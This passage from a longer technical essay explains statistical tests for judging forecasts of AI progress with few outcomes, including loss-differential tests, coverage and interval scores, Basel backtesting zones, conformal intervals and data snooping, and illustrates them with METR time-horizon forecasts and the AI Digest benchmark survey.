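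One of the package's alternatives suits overlapping forecasts and is simple enough to do by hand. Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller proposed dividing the record into a few blocks, averaging the differentials within each, and running an ordinary t-test on the block averages. For one-year forecasts of METR's series, the blocks can hardly be shorter than a year, which leaves about three blocks.

No correction is best at every forecast horizon. At one step ahead, Harvey and colleagues found that the corrected t-test is reliable and detects more real differences than the fixed-smoothing test. At several steps ahead they prefer fixed smoothing, with $m$ reduced to 1 when there are only eight errors. That controls false alarms but leaves the test with little power to detect real differences. They ran simulations with eight errors in which one method's mean squared error was twelve times the other's.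 At one step ahead, the t-test detected the difference 71% of the time at the 10% significance level. At six steps ahead, with strongly correlated errors, fixed smoothing detected it 21% of the time.

### When a bad baseline is hard to beat

All these corrections assume that the correlation between loss differentials fades fairly quickly. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2025) examines cases where it fades slowly. A simple baseline is a likely cause of slow fading, because it ignores new information and can stay wrong for a long time. The paper compares a simple statistical forecast of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2%, the central bank's target. The constant was less accurate at short lead times, but its errors were so persistent that the test could not reject equal accuracy. Persistent errors can therefore make a poor baseline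 harder to beat in a test than a good one.

In simulations for the paper's 2021 version, Coroneo and Iacone generated 50 loss differentials with different degrees of persistence and applied the fixed-smoothing test at the 5% level.

| Correlation between neighbouring differentials | False alarms when the methods are equal | Detections of a real difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 87% |
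| 0.75 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 42% | 46% |

At a correlation of 0.95, the test rejects almost as often when the methods are equally accurate as when they differ, so a rejection is little evidence of a difference. A no-change forecast for AI progress is likely to have this problem because its errors are all in the same direction, and in a monthly backtest with a one-year lead time most of them overlap. Coroneo and Iacone suggest first checking the differentials with a unit root test, which looks for persistence so strong that a series has no stable average. But with only a dozen correlated errors, that test also has little power.

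### The 2025 benchmark forecasts

The AI Digest survey asked for one forecast per benchmark on a single date, so its forecast windows don't overlap. Its five benchmark questions are a small, real test case. The table compares the absolute errors, in percentage points, of the survey median and a forecast of no change from the best scores after o3. A RE-Bench score of 1 counts as 100 points.

| Benchmark | Error of no change | Error of survey median | Loss differential |
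|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 52.0 | 3.0 | 49.0 |
| OSWorld | 48.1 | 12.6 | 35.5 |
| Cybench | 47.0 | 20.0 | 27.0 |
| FrontierMath | 16.7 | 0.7 | 16.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 9.2 | 7.1 | 2.1 |

The survey median won all five comparisons, and the sign test uses only that fact. If the two methods were equally likely to win each comparison, a method named in advance would win all five with probability 1/2⁵, or 3.1%. The probability that either method would win all five is twice that, 6.3%. The paired t-test also uses the sizes of the differences in error, which average 25.9 points with a standard deviation of 18.0, so $t$ = 25.9/(18.0/√5) = 3.2. This exceeds the 5% threshold of 2.78 for 4 degrees of freedom, and a value at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

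By either test the survey seems to have beaten the baseline, but there are several reasons to discount the result.

The result of the t-test depends on arbitrary choices. With squared errors instead of absolute ones, $t$ falls to 2.65, below the threshold. Without RE-Bench, whose scale isn't a percentage, $t$ is 2.8, below the threshold of 3.2 for 3 degrees of freedom. The starting scores also matter. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, reports that 138 people answered before OpenAI announced o3 and 275 afterwards. Measured from the scores before o3, $t$ rises to 6.4. The starting score for Cybench may have been out of date, since *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that the organisers did not know about an evaluation by the US AI Safety Institute while the survey was running.

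The five outcomes are also not independent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that performance on OSWorld and FrontierMath is quite correlated with performance on the other three, perhaps because all five reflect the same underlying capability. If every pair of the five differentials has a correlation of $\rho$, the t statistic is too large by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+4\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

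At a correlation of 0.3 this factor is 1.8, and dividing by it reduces the test statistic from 3.2 to 1.8. At 0.5 the statistic falls to 1.3, and a correlation of just 0.07 brings it below the threshold. We can't estimate the correlation from the five numbers, because a surprise that raises all of them together changes their average but not their spread. The sign test has the same weakness. If the five always moved together, a given forecast would have a 50% chance of winning all five comparisons even if the two forecasts were equally good.

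The most serious problem is the baseline, which is a forecast of no change. When a forecast and the outcome are both above the starting score, the forecast beats this baseline if the outcome gets more than halfway to it. The survey's respondents therefore only had to expect progress and overestimate it by less than a factor of two. On four of the five benchmarks, the outcome was higher than the survey median, so the loss differential is the rise that the median respondent forecast. On RE-Bench, for example, it is 1.10 minus 0.61, and it would have been the same if the final score had been far higher. On SWE-bench Verified, where the median was too high, the halfway mark was 79.9% and the result was 80.9%. If the best AI model had solved six fewer of the 500 problems, the survey would have lost on that benchmark and won four of five. With even odds on each benchmark, it would win at least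 four 19% of the time.

The comparison with Pimpale and colleagues' method is more informative, because that method also forecast progress. On the three benchmarks they share, the method's best forecasts were closer by 1 point on SWE-bench Verified and 4 points on Cybench, while the survey was closer by 37 points on RE-Bench. On average the survey was closer by 10.7 points, but the standard deviation is 22.9, so $t$ is 0.8, below the 4.30 needed for significance. The sign test could not have separated them, because even if one had been closer on all three benchmarks, the p-value would have been 1/8. The RE-Bench forecast also came from a modest scaffold, so the one large gap is hard to attribute to the method.

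Having many forecasters does not solve this problem. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that the second group forecast benchmarks slightly better (p = 0.39). Even a clear difference between the groups would have been based on the same five outcomes, and a year of slower progress could have reversed it.

### How many errors would be enough?

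The number of errors a test needs depends on the average loss differential divided by the standard deviation of the differentials. The table assumes independent, normally distributed differentials and a two-sided t-test at the 5% level.

| True advantage, in standard deviations | Errors needed for 80% power | Power with 3 errors | Power with 5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 128 | 6% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 34 | 8% | 14% |
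| 1 | 10 | 18% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 6 | 32% | 71% |

The survey's advantage over the no-change forecast was 1.4 standard deviations, which is about the smallest difference a test can usually detect with five errors. Its advantage over the extrapolation was only 0.47 standard deviations, and confirming a difference of that size would take nearly 40 independent outcomes. Differences between two sensible methods are often smaller still, because both follow the same trend and fail to predict the same surprises.

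The table assumes independent errors. METR's series has produced three non-overlapping one-year outcomes, so a test of one-year forecasts on that series alone would not have ten until the early 2030s. Adding benchmarks shortens the wait only to the extent that they vary independently. Ten benchmarks whose differentials have a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

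Low power also makes significant results misleading. With three errors and an advantage of half a standard deviation, the test rejects equal accuracy 8% of the time, barely more than the 5% when there is no advantage. Those rejections come from samples in which the differentials were unusually large or uniform, so the winning method's estimated advantage is usually too big.

With only a few errors to compare, a test that finds no difference is weak evidence that two methods are equally good. The range of differences consistent with the data is more useful. For the survey and the extrapolation, the 95% interval for the average difference runs from 67 points in the survey's favour to 46 points in the extrapolation's.

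### When one method contains the other

Some comparisons are between a simple method and an extended version of it. For example, a curve that allows the time horizon's growth rate to rise becomes an exponential trend when the term for that rise is set to zero. Statisticians say that the larger model nests the smaller one.

If the extra term is useless, the larger model's estimate of it still won't be exactly zero, so its forecasts will differ from the smaller model's by random amounts. These differences are unrelated to the smaller model's error $e_1$. Since $e_2 = e_1 + (\hat y_1-\hat y_2)$, the larger model's expected squared error is higher by the average of $(\hat y_1-\hat y_2)^2$. If the extra term typically moves a forecast by 0.3 doublings, the larger model's mean squared error is about 0.09 higher. The two models are therefore not expected to tie when the extra term is useless, and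 the Diebold–Mariano test is biased towards the smaller one.

Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a correction in 2007, which adds the expected penalty back:

$$f_t = e_{1t}^2-\left[e_{2t}^2-(\hat y_{1t}-\hat y_{2t})^2\right]=2\,e_{1t}\,(\hat y_{2t}-\hat y_{1t})$$

The right-hand side is positive when the larger model moved the smaller model's forecast in the direction of the actual outcome. The tester computes a t statistic for the average of $f_t$ and rejects the smaller model at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds about 1.645. The test is one-sided because the larger model can't be worse if its extra term is known exactly.

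But Clark and West's corrected test can favour a larger model whose forecasts were less accurate, because it tests whether the extra term is real. A forecaster with a dozen data points may do better without a term that is real but badly estimated. The uncorrected comparison is therefore usually the relevant one for choosing a method for the next forecast, and the corrected one for arguing that METR's trend is truly accelerating.

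One of two researchers who had surveyed these tests wrote on a forum of the software company Estima, under the heading *DMARIANO*, that the ordinary test is conservative for nested models at short lead times. If it rejects the small model in favour of the large one, that is a good sign that the large model is more accurate. In their survey, the two researchers preferred a bootstrap, which sets the threshold by simulating the data many times.

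Two models can also overlap without either containing the other, for instance if both use release date and each adds a different measure of compute. If the added measures are useless, the forecasts become almost identical, and the test divides one number near zero by another. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, avoid this by adding a small random disturbance to both the numerator and denominator of the test statistic, so the tester doesn't need to check first whether the models overlap.

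### Diebold's warning

Diebold himself writes in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015) that the test was meant for comparing forecasts, not models. Much of the later literature instead fits models to part of the data, forecasts the rest, and uses the test to choose a winner. He argues that there are simpler and more convincing ways to choose between models, which use the full sample.

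To decide whether an exponential or a faster curve better describes METR's series, a full-sample comparison fits both curves to all the AI models and penalises the more flexible one for its extra parameter. A backtest fits the curves to only the early models and judges them by a few late errors, so it makes less use of the data. Holding data back may not prevent overfitting, because a tester who already knows the whole series can adjust a method until it does well on the held-out part. A section below covers the problem of choosing among many tried methods.

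Hansen and Timmermann (2015), replying in the same journal, attribute much of the test's success to this use. They describe the test as essentially a t statistic made robust to correlation, and say it would have had far fewer applications if it could compare only survey forecasts, which are scarce.

A full-sample comparison assumes that the same process produced all the data, which is doubtful for an AI trend measured on tasks that change partway through. A backtest doesn't need this assumption, and it measures how far a method would have missed. The test is best justified for live forecasts, for which Diebold intended it, because no one can refit a forecast that is already public.

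### Adding evidence as it arrives

The tests above assume that the tester fixed the number of errors in advance, but people look at a live forecast's score after every outcome. Someone who runs a 5% test after each of five equal batches of data, and stops at the first significant result, will wrongly find a difference between two equally accurate forecasts about 14% of the time.

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) offers a method that stays valid however often the tester checks the results and whenever the tester stops. It uses an e-process, which works like the wealth of a gambler betting against the null hypothesis. The gambler starts with 1 unit and accepts only bets that would have no expected profit if the null hypothesis were true. If it is true, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the tester can reject the null hypothesis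 at the 5% level as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

In the simplest version, the gambler bets on which of two methods will come closer on the next outcome. Suppose the gambler starts with 1 and stakes half of the current wealth on method A each time, at even odds. Each win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each loss by 0.5. Seven straight wins bring it to 17.1, and eight bring it to 25.6. With one loss, it takes ten wins to pass 20. A gambler who stakes everything each time reaches 32 after five straight wins, the reciprocal of the sign test's 1/32, but a single loss leaves nothing to bet.

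This version tests whether A ever has a better than even chance on the next outcome. Choe and Ramdas prefer to test whether A has been better on average over the whole period, because a method that wins only occasionally is of little use. Their approach also produces a confidence sequence, a running interval for the average difference that is valid at all times simultaneously.

Sequential tests need a larger sample. Choe and Ramdas compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts of 25,165 baseball games with those implied by Las Vegas betting odds. The betting odds were better on average, but the interval for the difference excluded zero consistently only after about 10,000 games. The method also requires bounded scores. Errors on a percentage scale meet this requirement, but errors in time horizons have no upper limit, so the tester must cap them or use a variant that holds only approximately. Coroneo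 and Iacone (2025) consider sequential tests promising for strongly dependent data because they need no assumption about the dependence, but see the bounds as a limit on their use.

The AI Digest survey ran again for 2026, so the same questions can yield outcomes year after year, but the evidence would grow slowly. All the benchmark outcomes of one year arrive together and may be strongly correlated, so the gambler can't bet the winnings from Cybench on OSWorld. A safe way to combine them is to split the stake equally among the benchmarks. If the gambler stakes half the wealth, winning every bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5, the same as winning one bet with the whole stake, and winning four out of five multiplies it by 1.3. The gambler would have to win every bet for eight years for the wealth to pass 20. The 2025 wins can't count towards this, because the gambler has to choose the bet before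 knowing the outcome.

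## How can prediction intervals be checked against a handful of outcomes?

Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast gave a 60% chance of an outcome between about 15 hours (the 20th percentile) and about 40 hours (the 80th percentile). Forecasters call such a range a prediction interval. A tester can check intervals by counting how many outcomes fall inside them, without a rival method or a baseline.

### Coverage and width

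The nominal coverage of prediction intervals is the share of outcomes that the forecaster says they will contain, which is 60% in Cotra's case. The actual coverage is the share they would contain over a very long record, which a tester can only estimate from the hits and misses so far. METR's November figure of 27 hours, the nearest thing to an outcome yet, lies inside Cotra's interval. But intervals with an actual coverage of only 30% would also contain the first outcome 30% of the time.

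An interval that contains the outcome is also less informative if it is wide. A forecast of between one second and a million hours would almost certainly be correct, but it would be useless. Pimpale and colleagues' 95% interval for the date when AI models would reach a score of 1.0 on RE-Bench may have contained the true date, but it spanned almost eight years.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured the coverage and width of 90% intervals from 11 AI models on 1,000 numerical questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage, 79.1%, and the lowest was 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance moves a coverage estimate by only about one percentage point, so the models were clearly overconfident. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 had almost the same coverage, 75.3% and 74.6%, but GPT-5.1 did clearly better on a score that also takes width into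 account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave wide intervals but covered only 68.0% of the answers.

### The interval score

The score that Qin and Andriushchenko used goes back to Robert Winkler in 1972. For an interval from $l$ to $u$, an outcome $y$ and a nominal miss rate $\alpha$, it is

$$S_\alpha(l,u,y)=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\,\max(l-y,\,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\,\max(y-u,\,0)$$

The interval score adds the width of the interval to a penalty for any outcome that falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The penalty is proportional to the distance of the miss and is heavier for intervals with higher nominal coverage. Each unit outside the interval adds 5 to the score for a 60% interval and 40 for a 95% interval.

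It makes sense to apply the score to the logarithms of time horizons. Cotra's interval from 15 to 40 hours is log₂(40/15), or 1.4 doublings, wide. If the outcome is 27 hours, her score is the interval's width, 1.4. If it is 100 hours, the outcome lies 1.32 doublings above the interval, and her score is 1.4 + 5 × 1.32, or 8.0. The table compares her interval with an invented 60% interval from 10 to 80 hours.

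| Outcome | Score for 15 to 40 hours | Score for 10 to 80 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 54 hours | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 100 hours | 8.0 | 4.6 |

Her narrower interval does better than the wider one if the right outcome is METR's 27 hours, but worse if it is 54 hours, as METR's latest doubling time implies.

Forecasters get the best average score by reporting the percentiles they believe, so they gain nothing on average by deliberately widening or narrowing their intervals. Doornik, Castle and Hendry (2020) describe a small test of this in *Card forecasts for M4*. They submitted 90% intervals, although M4 scored entries on 95% intervals, because the narrower ones had scored slightly better on yearly data. They later found that the narrower intervals did not score better on the other kinds of series.

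The interval score can be computed from a single outcome, but comparing two methods with it takes as many independent outcomes as comparing them with any other loss. It may take more, because a few large penalties for misses dominate the average. For example, a method that gives ten 95% intervals might have no misses and score very well, though a single miss would have ranked it last.

### Counting hits

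The standard test of coverage comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. If the intervals have the right coverage $c$ and the outcomes are independent, the number of hits $x$ in $n$ outcomes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin. Kupiec's statistic compares how well the nominal coverage and the observed hit rate explain the data:

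$$LR=2\left[x\ln\frac{x/n}{c}+(n-x)\ln\frac{1-x/n}{1-c}\right]$$

A term with a count of zero drops out. If the coverage is right, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time in large samples.

With only ten independent outcomes, a likelihood-ratio test of coverage at the 5% level rejects correct 80% intervals 14% of the time. The test rejects when its statistic exceeds 3.84. If the intervals contain five of the ten outcomes, the statistic is 4.46 and the test rejects them as too narrow. If they contain all ten, the statistic is also 4.46 and the test rejects them as too wide, even though correct 80% intervals contain all ten outcomes 10.7% of the time.

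With so few outcomes, adding up the binomial probabilities directly is better. If the actual coverage is 80%, the chance of five hits or fewer in ten is 3.3%, and the chance of six or fewer is 12.1%. A test for intervals that are too narrow, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%, therefore rejects 80% coverage at five hits or fewer. The table shows how often this exact test detects intervals that are much too narrow.

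| Independent outcomes | Rejects 80% intervals at | False alarms | Detects actual coverage of 60% | Detects actual coverage of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 hit or fewer | 0.7% | 9% | 19% |
| 10 | 5 hits or fewer | 3.3% | 37% | 62% |
| 20 | 12 hits or fewer | 3.2% | 58% | 87% |
| 50 | 34 hits or fewer | 3.1% | 90% | over 99% |

A test on ten outcomes will probably pass a forecaster whose intervals miss twice as often as claimed. Catching that forecaster 80% of the time takes about 35 independent outcomes. METR's series has only three non-overlapping one-year outcomes so far. With three, the test rejects the intervals only if they miss every outcome, and even intervals with 50% coverage would do that only one time in eight.

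A good record is also weak evidence that the intervals are sound. Five hits out of five are compatible with actual coverage as low as 55%, because intervals with 55% coverage would hit five times in a row about 5% of the time. Ten out of ten are compatible with coverage as low as 74%. To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 80%, a method needs 14 straight hits. To show that coverage is at least 90%, the method needs 29 straight hits, or 45 out of 46.

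### Misses that come together

Two forecasting methods can have the same coverage, meaning the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, but miss at different times. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, criticised the usual practice of testing only overall coverage. If the size of forecast errors varies over time, intervals of constant width are too wide in calm periods and too narrow in turbulent ones. Their average coverage can be right even though they miss too often in turbulent periods, when users most need them.

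Christoffersen's test looks at consecutive outcomes. The tester counts how often a miss follows a hit and how often a miss follows another miss. If misses are independent, the two rates should be about equal. With $\pi_{01}$ for the rate of misses after a hit, $\pi_{11}$ for the rate after a miss, $\pi$ for the rate overall, and $n_{ij}$ for the number of moves from state $i$ to state $j$ (0 for a hit, 1 for a miss),

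$$LR_{\text{ind}}=2\ln\frac{(1-\pi_{01})^{n_{00}}\,\pi_{01}^{\,n_{01}}\,(1-\pi_{11})^{n_{10}}\,\pi_{11}^{\,n_{11}}}{(1-\pi)^{n_{00}+n_{10}}\;\pi^{\,n_{01}+n_{11}}}$$

The threshold is again 3.84. The tester can check the rate and the clustering together by adding this statistic to Kupiec's and comparing the sum with 5.99.

The test is erratic on short records. If three misses in a row come fifth, sixth and seventh in ten outcomes, the statistic is 2.2 and the test does not reject. If they come last, the statistic is 5.7 and the test rejects, because no hit has yet followed a miss. The test needs enough misses to estimate how often one follows another, and correct 90% intervals produce only two in twenty outcomes on average. It also assumes that the forecast windows don't overlap. Monthly forecasts made a year ahead are affected by most of the same surprises, so even a correct method will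 have runs of misses.

Forecasts of AI progress for the same year tend to miss together even when they concern different quantities, as four of the five benchmark medians in the AI Digest survey did. A new training technique can raise many scores within months, and investment growth and the pace of model releases affect every series.

A tester who scores many benchmarks at the end of one year mostly learns whether that year was typical. Suppose that AI capabilities jump in one year out of five, and a method's 80% intervals cover only 40% of outcomes in those years and 90% in the others. Average coverage is then 80%, as intended. If a tester scores ten benchmarks in ten different years, the binomial test rejects this method 3% of the time. If all ten outcomes come from one year, it rejects the method 17% of the time, nearly always because the tester picked a year with a jump. The probability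 that all ten outcomes fall inside their intervals also rises, from 11% to 28%.

### The probability integral transform

Coverage tests use only whether an outcome fell inside the interval. If the forecaster gives a full probability distribution, the tester can also use where it fell. The probability integral transform is the share of the forecast distribution that lies below the outcome:

$$u_t=F_t(y_t)$$

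Here $F_t(y)$ is the probability the forecaster assigned to a value of $y$ or less. Cotra's distribution has a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. If its upper half is normal on a log scale, outcomes of 27 and 100 hours have transforms of 0.58 and 0.99.

If the forecasts are correct, outcomes fall below the forecast's 10th percentile 10% of the time, below its 20th percentile 20% of the time, and so on. A histogram of the outcomes' percentiles is then flat. Peaks at both ends mean that outcomes fall in the tails too often, so the forecast distributions are too narrow. A hump in the middle means they are too wide. A histogram that rises to the right means the forecasts are too low.

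With ten outcomes, the histogram is mostly noise. If the tester sorts them into five bars, each should contain two on average, but correct forecasts leave at least one bar empty 48% of the time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test avoids the choice of bars by comparing the share of transforms below each value with the share expected. It rejects at the 5% level only if the largest gap is at least 41 percentage points with ten outcomes, or about 13 with a hundred. Like the binomial test, it assumes independent outcomes, and it requires the forecaster to publish a distribution or many percentiles. Most published forecasts of AI progress give two or three percentiles, so a tester has to guess the rest, as in the calculation for Cotra.

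### What the M competitions found

The M competitions have enough series to measure coverage well. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* (1987) examined the 1,001 series of the first competition. In the past data used to fit the methods, about as many observations fell outside the intervals as theory predicts, but many more did in new data for most series, methods and lead times.

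In-sample errors understate a forecast's uncertainty because the method was fitted to the same data, and because using them assumes that the future will follow the same pattern. *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) also gives two psychological reasons why people generally underestimate uncertainty. They like to extend the present in a straight line, and believing that they can predict the future calms their fear of it.

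The M4 competition scored prediction intervals as well as point forecasts. According to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page, the organisers ranked intervals by a scaled version of the interval score and also reported how far each method's coverage was from 95%. The two methods with the most accurate point forecasts, Slawek Smyl's and the runner-up's, also had accurate 95% intervals. The University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions* describes these two as the first methods known to the organisers that did not considerably underestimate uncertainty.

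Well-calibrated intervals are possible, but entrants in the M4 forecasting competition had 100,000 series to tune them on. Doornik and colleagues held back the last observations of each series, tried different width multipliers, and kept the one with the best interval score for each frequency, from hourly to yearly. With 23,000 yearly series, they could also see that standard intervals were too wide one year ahead and too narrow six years ahead, an error that an average over all lead times would partly hide. Nobody can tune intervals for AI trends this way, because there are only a few series and they move together. A forecaster could use M4's widths, but that assumes AI progress is about as predictable as the business and economic series in M4.

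### A test that states its own error rates

Bank regulators face a similar problem when they decide whether to trust large banks' own models for calculating how much capital they need against trading losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets out a method. Each day, the model gives a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. The supervisor counts the days with a larger loss, called exceptions, over the last 250 trading days. An accurate model has 2.5 exceptions on average.

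The Committee calculated how often accurate and inaccurate models would produce each number of exceptions, and published the results with the rules. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 12.8% of models with an actual coverage of 97%. No single threshold made both errors rare, so the Committee used three zones.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Chance for an accurate model (99%) | Chance for a model with 97% coverage |
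|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 22.1% |

A result in the green zone has no consequences for the bank. In the red zone, the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty and raises the bank's capital requirement. The yellow zone contains results that either a sound or a faulty model could plausibly produce. There the requirement usually rises with the number of exceptions, unless the bank can show that its model is sound. The bank has to document and explain every exception, for example as a miscalculated correlation, a large trade during the day or bad luck. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's current *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* keeps the same boundaries but calls the middle zone amber.

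The Committee points out that the difference between 97% and 99% coverage matters. If trading results are normally distributed, a model's loss estimate must be nearly 25% larger for 99% coverage than for 97%.

For other sample sizes, the rules start the yellow zone at the first number of misses for which an accurate model would have that many or fewer at least 95% of the time. For the red zone, the figure is 99.99%. Applied to ten 80% intervals, this gives:

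| Zone | Misses in ten | Actual coverage 80% | Actual coverage 60% | Actual coverage 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 3 | 88% | 38% | 17% |
| Yellow | 4 to 6 | 12% | 56% | 66% |
| Red | 7 or more | 0.1% | 5% | 17% |

With only ten outcomes, a bad method will rarely land in the red zone, and a method with 60% coverage still has a 38% chance of landing in the green zone. But a forecaster who publishes such a table before the outcomes arrive has stated what each result will mean and how often it will mislead. Four misses out of ten would then be a reason to ask for more evidence, such as an explanation of each miss.

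The Basel test is stronger than any test of AI forecasts can be for now, for two reasons. A bank collects 250 outcomes in a year, while a one-year forecast of a single AI series yields one independent outcome a year. The Committee also chose to test one-day losses, although the 1996 capital rules used a ten-day period, because a bank's holdings change too much in ten days for a fair comparison. This gave it more outcomes, but tested a shorter lead time than the one that mattered.

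The probabilities in the rules assume that exceptions are independent. But a sudden change in markets can cause many exceptions, so the Committee allowed supervisors to treat such cases more leniently, for instance by only requiring the bank to update its model quickly. It limited this leniency to extraordinary circumstances because otherwise every bank with a bad record would ask for it. Forecasters of AI progress could make the same excuse whenever a new kind of AI model appears.

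### Conformal prediction

A tester can also build the intervals from past forecast errors. Conformal prediction does this without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. The tester ranks $m$ past errors by absolute size. If the next error is equally likely to take any rank among all $m+1$, the chance that it is the largest is $1/(m+1)$. An interval that extends from the forecast by the largest past error in each direction therefore contains the outcome with a probability of at least $m/(m+1)$.

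A 90% interval needs at least nine past errors, and a 95% interval needs at least 19. With $m$ past errors and a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, the half-width is the $k$-th smallest error, where $k$ is $(1-\alpha)(m+1)$ rounded up. With eight errors and a 90% target, $k$ is nine, but there is no ninth error, so the only interval that meets the target is infinitely wide.

The small backtest from the first section has three errors, so it can support at most a 75% interval. On a log scale, constant growth missed o3 by 0.72 doublings, GPT-5 by 0.07 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.16. The largest error is a factor of 1.65. For Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, constant growth predicts 7.4 hours. Dividing and multiplying that by 1.65 gives an interval of 4.5 to 12.2 hours. METR's estimate of about 12 hours falls just inside it, but METR's own interval for that estimate was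 so wide that we can't tell whether the true value does too.

Even when the assumption holds, 90% is the average coverage over all the sets of past errors a forecaster might have drawn. With nine errors, there is a 13% chance that the largest is so small that the interval's actual coverage is below 80%.

The assumption, which statisticians call exchangeability, is that the order of the errors carries no information. An accelerating trend violates it because recent errors are larger than old ones. If errors are normally distributed and the next one comes from a distribution 1.5 times as wide as that of the past errors, the 90% interval from nine errors covers only about 75% of outcomes.

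Halkiewicz (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence*, studies a common remedy, which is to use only the $m$ most recent errors from a rolling-origin test. A short window is less out of date but contains fewer errors. Halkiewicz derives a limit on how far the actual coverage can be from the nominal one. Leaving out two terms, for the error in fitting the forecasting method and a small remainder, it has the form

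$$|\text{actual}-\text{nominal}|\;\le\; r\sqrt{\frac{1}{4m}+\frac{8A}{m}}\;+\;L\,\frac{m}{T}$$

where $T$ is the length of the series, $A$ measures the dependence between errors, $L$ measures how fast their distribution drifts, and $r$ is at least 1 and depends on the shape of that distribution. The first term shrinks as the window grows and the second increases. The best window grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$.

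For a series of 26 AI models, $T^{2/3}$ is about nine, and nine errors are just enough for a 90% interval. But the best window varies by series, and in the tests on six real series it ranged from 0.05 to 4.6 times $T^{2/3}$. With nine errors, the first term is at least 1/6 even if the errors are independent and there is no drift, so the formula allows a 90% interval to cover only 73% of outcomes. Reducing that term to two percentage points takes 625 errors.

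Prediction intervals based on recent forecast errors did well on long series. The six real series included inflation, share prices and electricity demand, and the shortest had several hundred observations. In 31 of 36 comparisons, intervals based on recent errors scored better than those based on the full history of errors. Coverage was within two percentage points of the 90% target on every series at one and five steps ahead, but it was less reliable at 22 steps. At that horizon, coverage for US unemployment fell to 81%, which Halkiewicz attributes to a forecasting method that did not suit such a persistent series.

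Long lead times create another problem for AI forecasts. Halkiewicz's algorithm requires errors up to the period before the forecast, but these are available only when forecasting one step ahead. For a one-year forecast made in December 2026, the newest available error comes from a forecast made in December 2025. The theory also assumes that the errors change gradually. If a new training technique makes scores jump in the meantime, the window will contain only errors from before the jump.

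## How can a poor method pass a backtest?

The tests in the last two sections assume that the tester picked one method before seeing the outcomes, but researchers usually try several curves, start dates and benchmarks on the same few years of data and publish the version that did best. Economists call this data mining or data snooping. It can give a method with no skill a good backtest, even if every calculation is correct.

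### The best of twenty methods

Suppose a researcher backtests 20 equally accurate methods. Luck moves each method's average error a little away from its long-run value, typically by one standard error. If the 20 scores are independent and normally distributed, the best one will on average look about 1.9 standard errors better than it is. For $N$ methods, the expected luck of the winner is approximately

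$$E[\max\nolimits_N]\approx(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is about 0.577, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. For 20 methods, the formula gives 0.423 × 1.645 + 0.577 × 2.088, or 1.90. The table also shows how often at least one method would pass a one-sided 5% test if all of them were exactly as good as the baseline.

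| Independent methods tried | Expected luck of the best, in standard errors | Chance that at least one passes a 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 64% |
| 45 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 99% |

Luck helps the winner less when the methods are similar. If the scores of the 20 methods are correlated at 0.7, the winner's expected luck falls from 1.9 to 1.0 standard errors.

*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) illustrates the effect with a newsletter scam. A swindler tells half of a mailing list that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. Each week he writes again only to those who received the correct forecast, splitting them in half the same way. If the list starts with 1,024 people, 32 will have received five correct forecasts after five weeks, and some may pay for the sixth.

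The same thing can happen without fraud when people choose forecasters by their record. If all 421 respondents to the AI Digest survey had been equally skilled, the best of them would still have looked about three standard errors better than average.

### How long does a backtest have to be?

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, turned this effect into a minimum length for a backtest. They scored investment strategies by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a risk-free asset, divided by the variability of the returns. For a strategy with no skill, the yearly ratio estimated from $y$ years of data has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{y}$. The best of $N$ such strategies therefore has an expected ratio of $E[\max_N]/\sqrt{y}$. To keep that below a target $S$, the backtest must last at least

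$$y_{\min}\approx\left(\frac{E[\max_N]}{S}\right)^2<\frac{2\ln N}{S^2}$$

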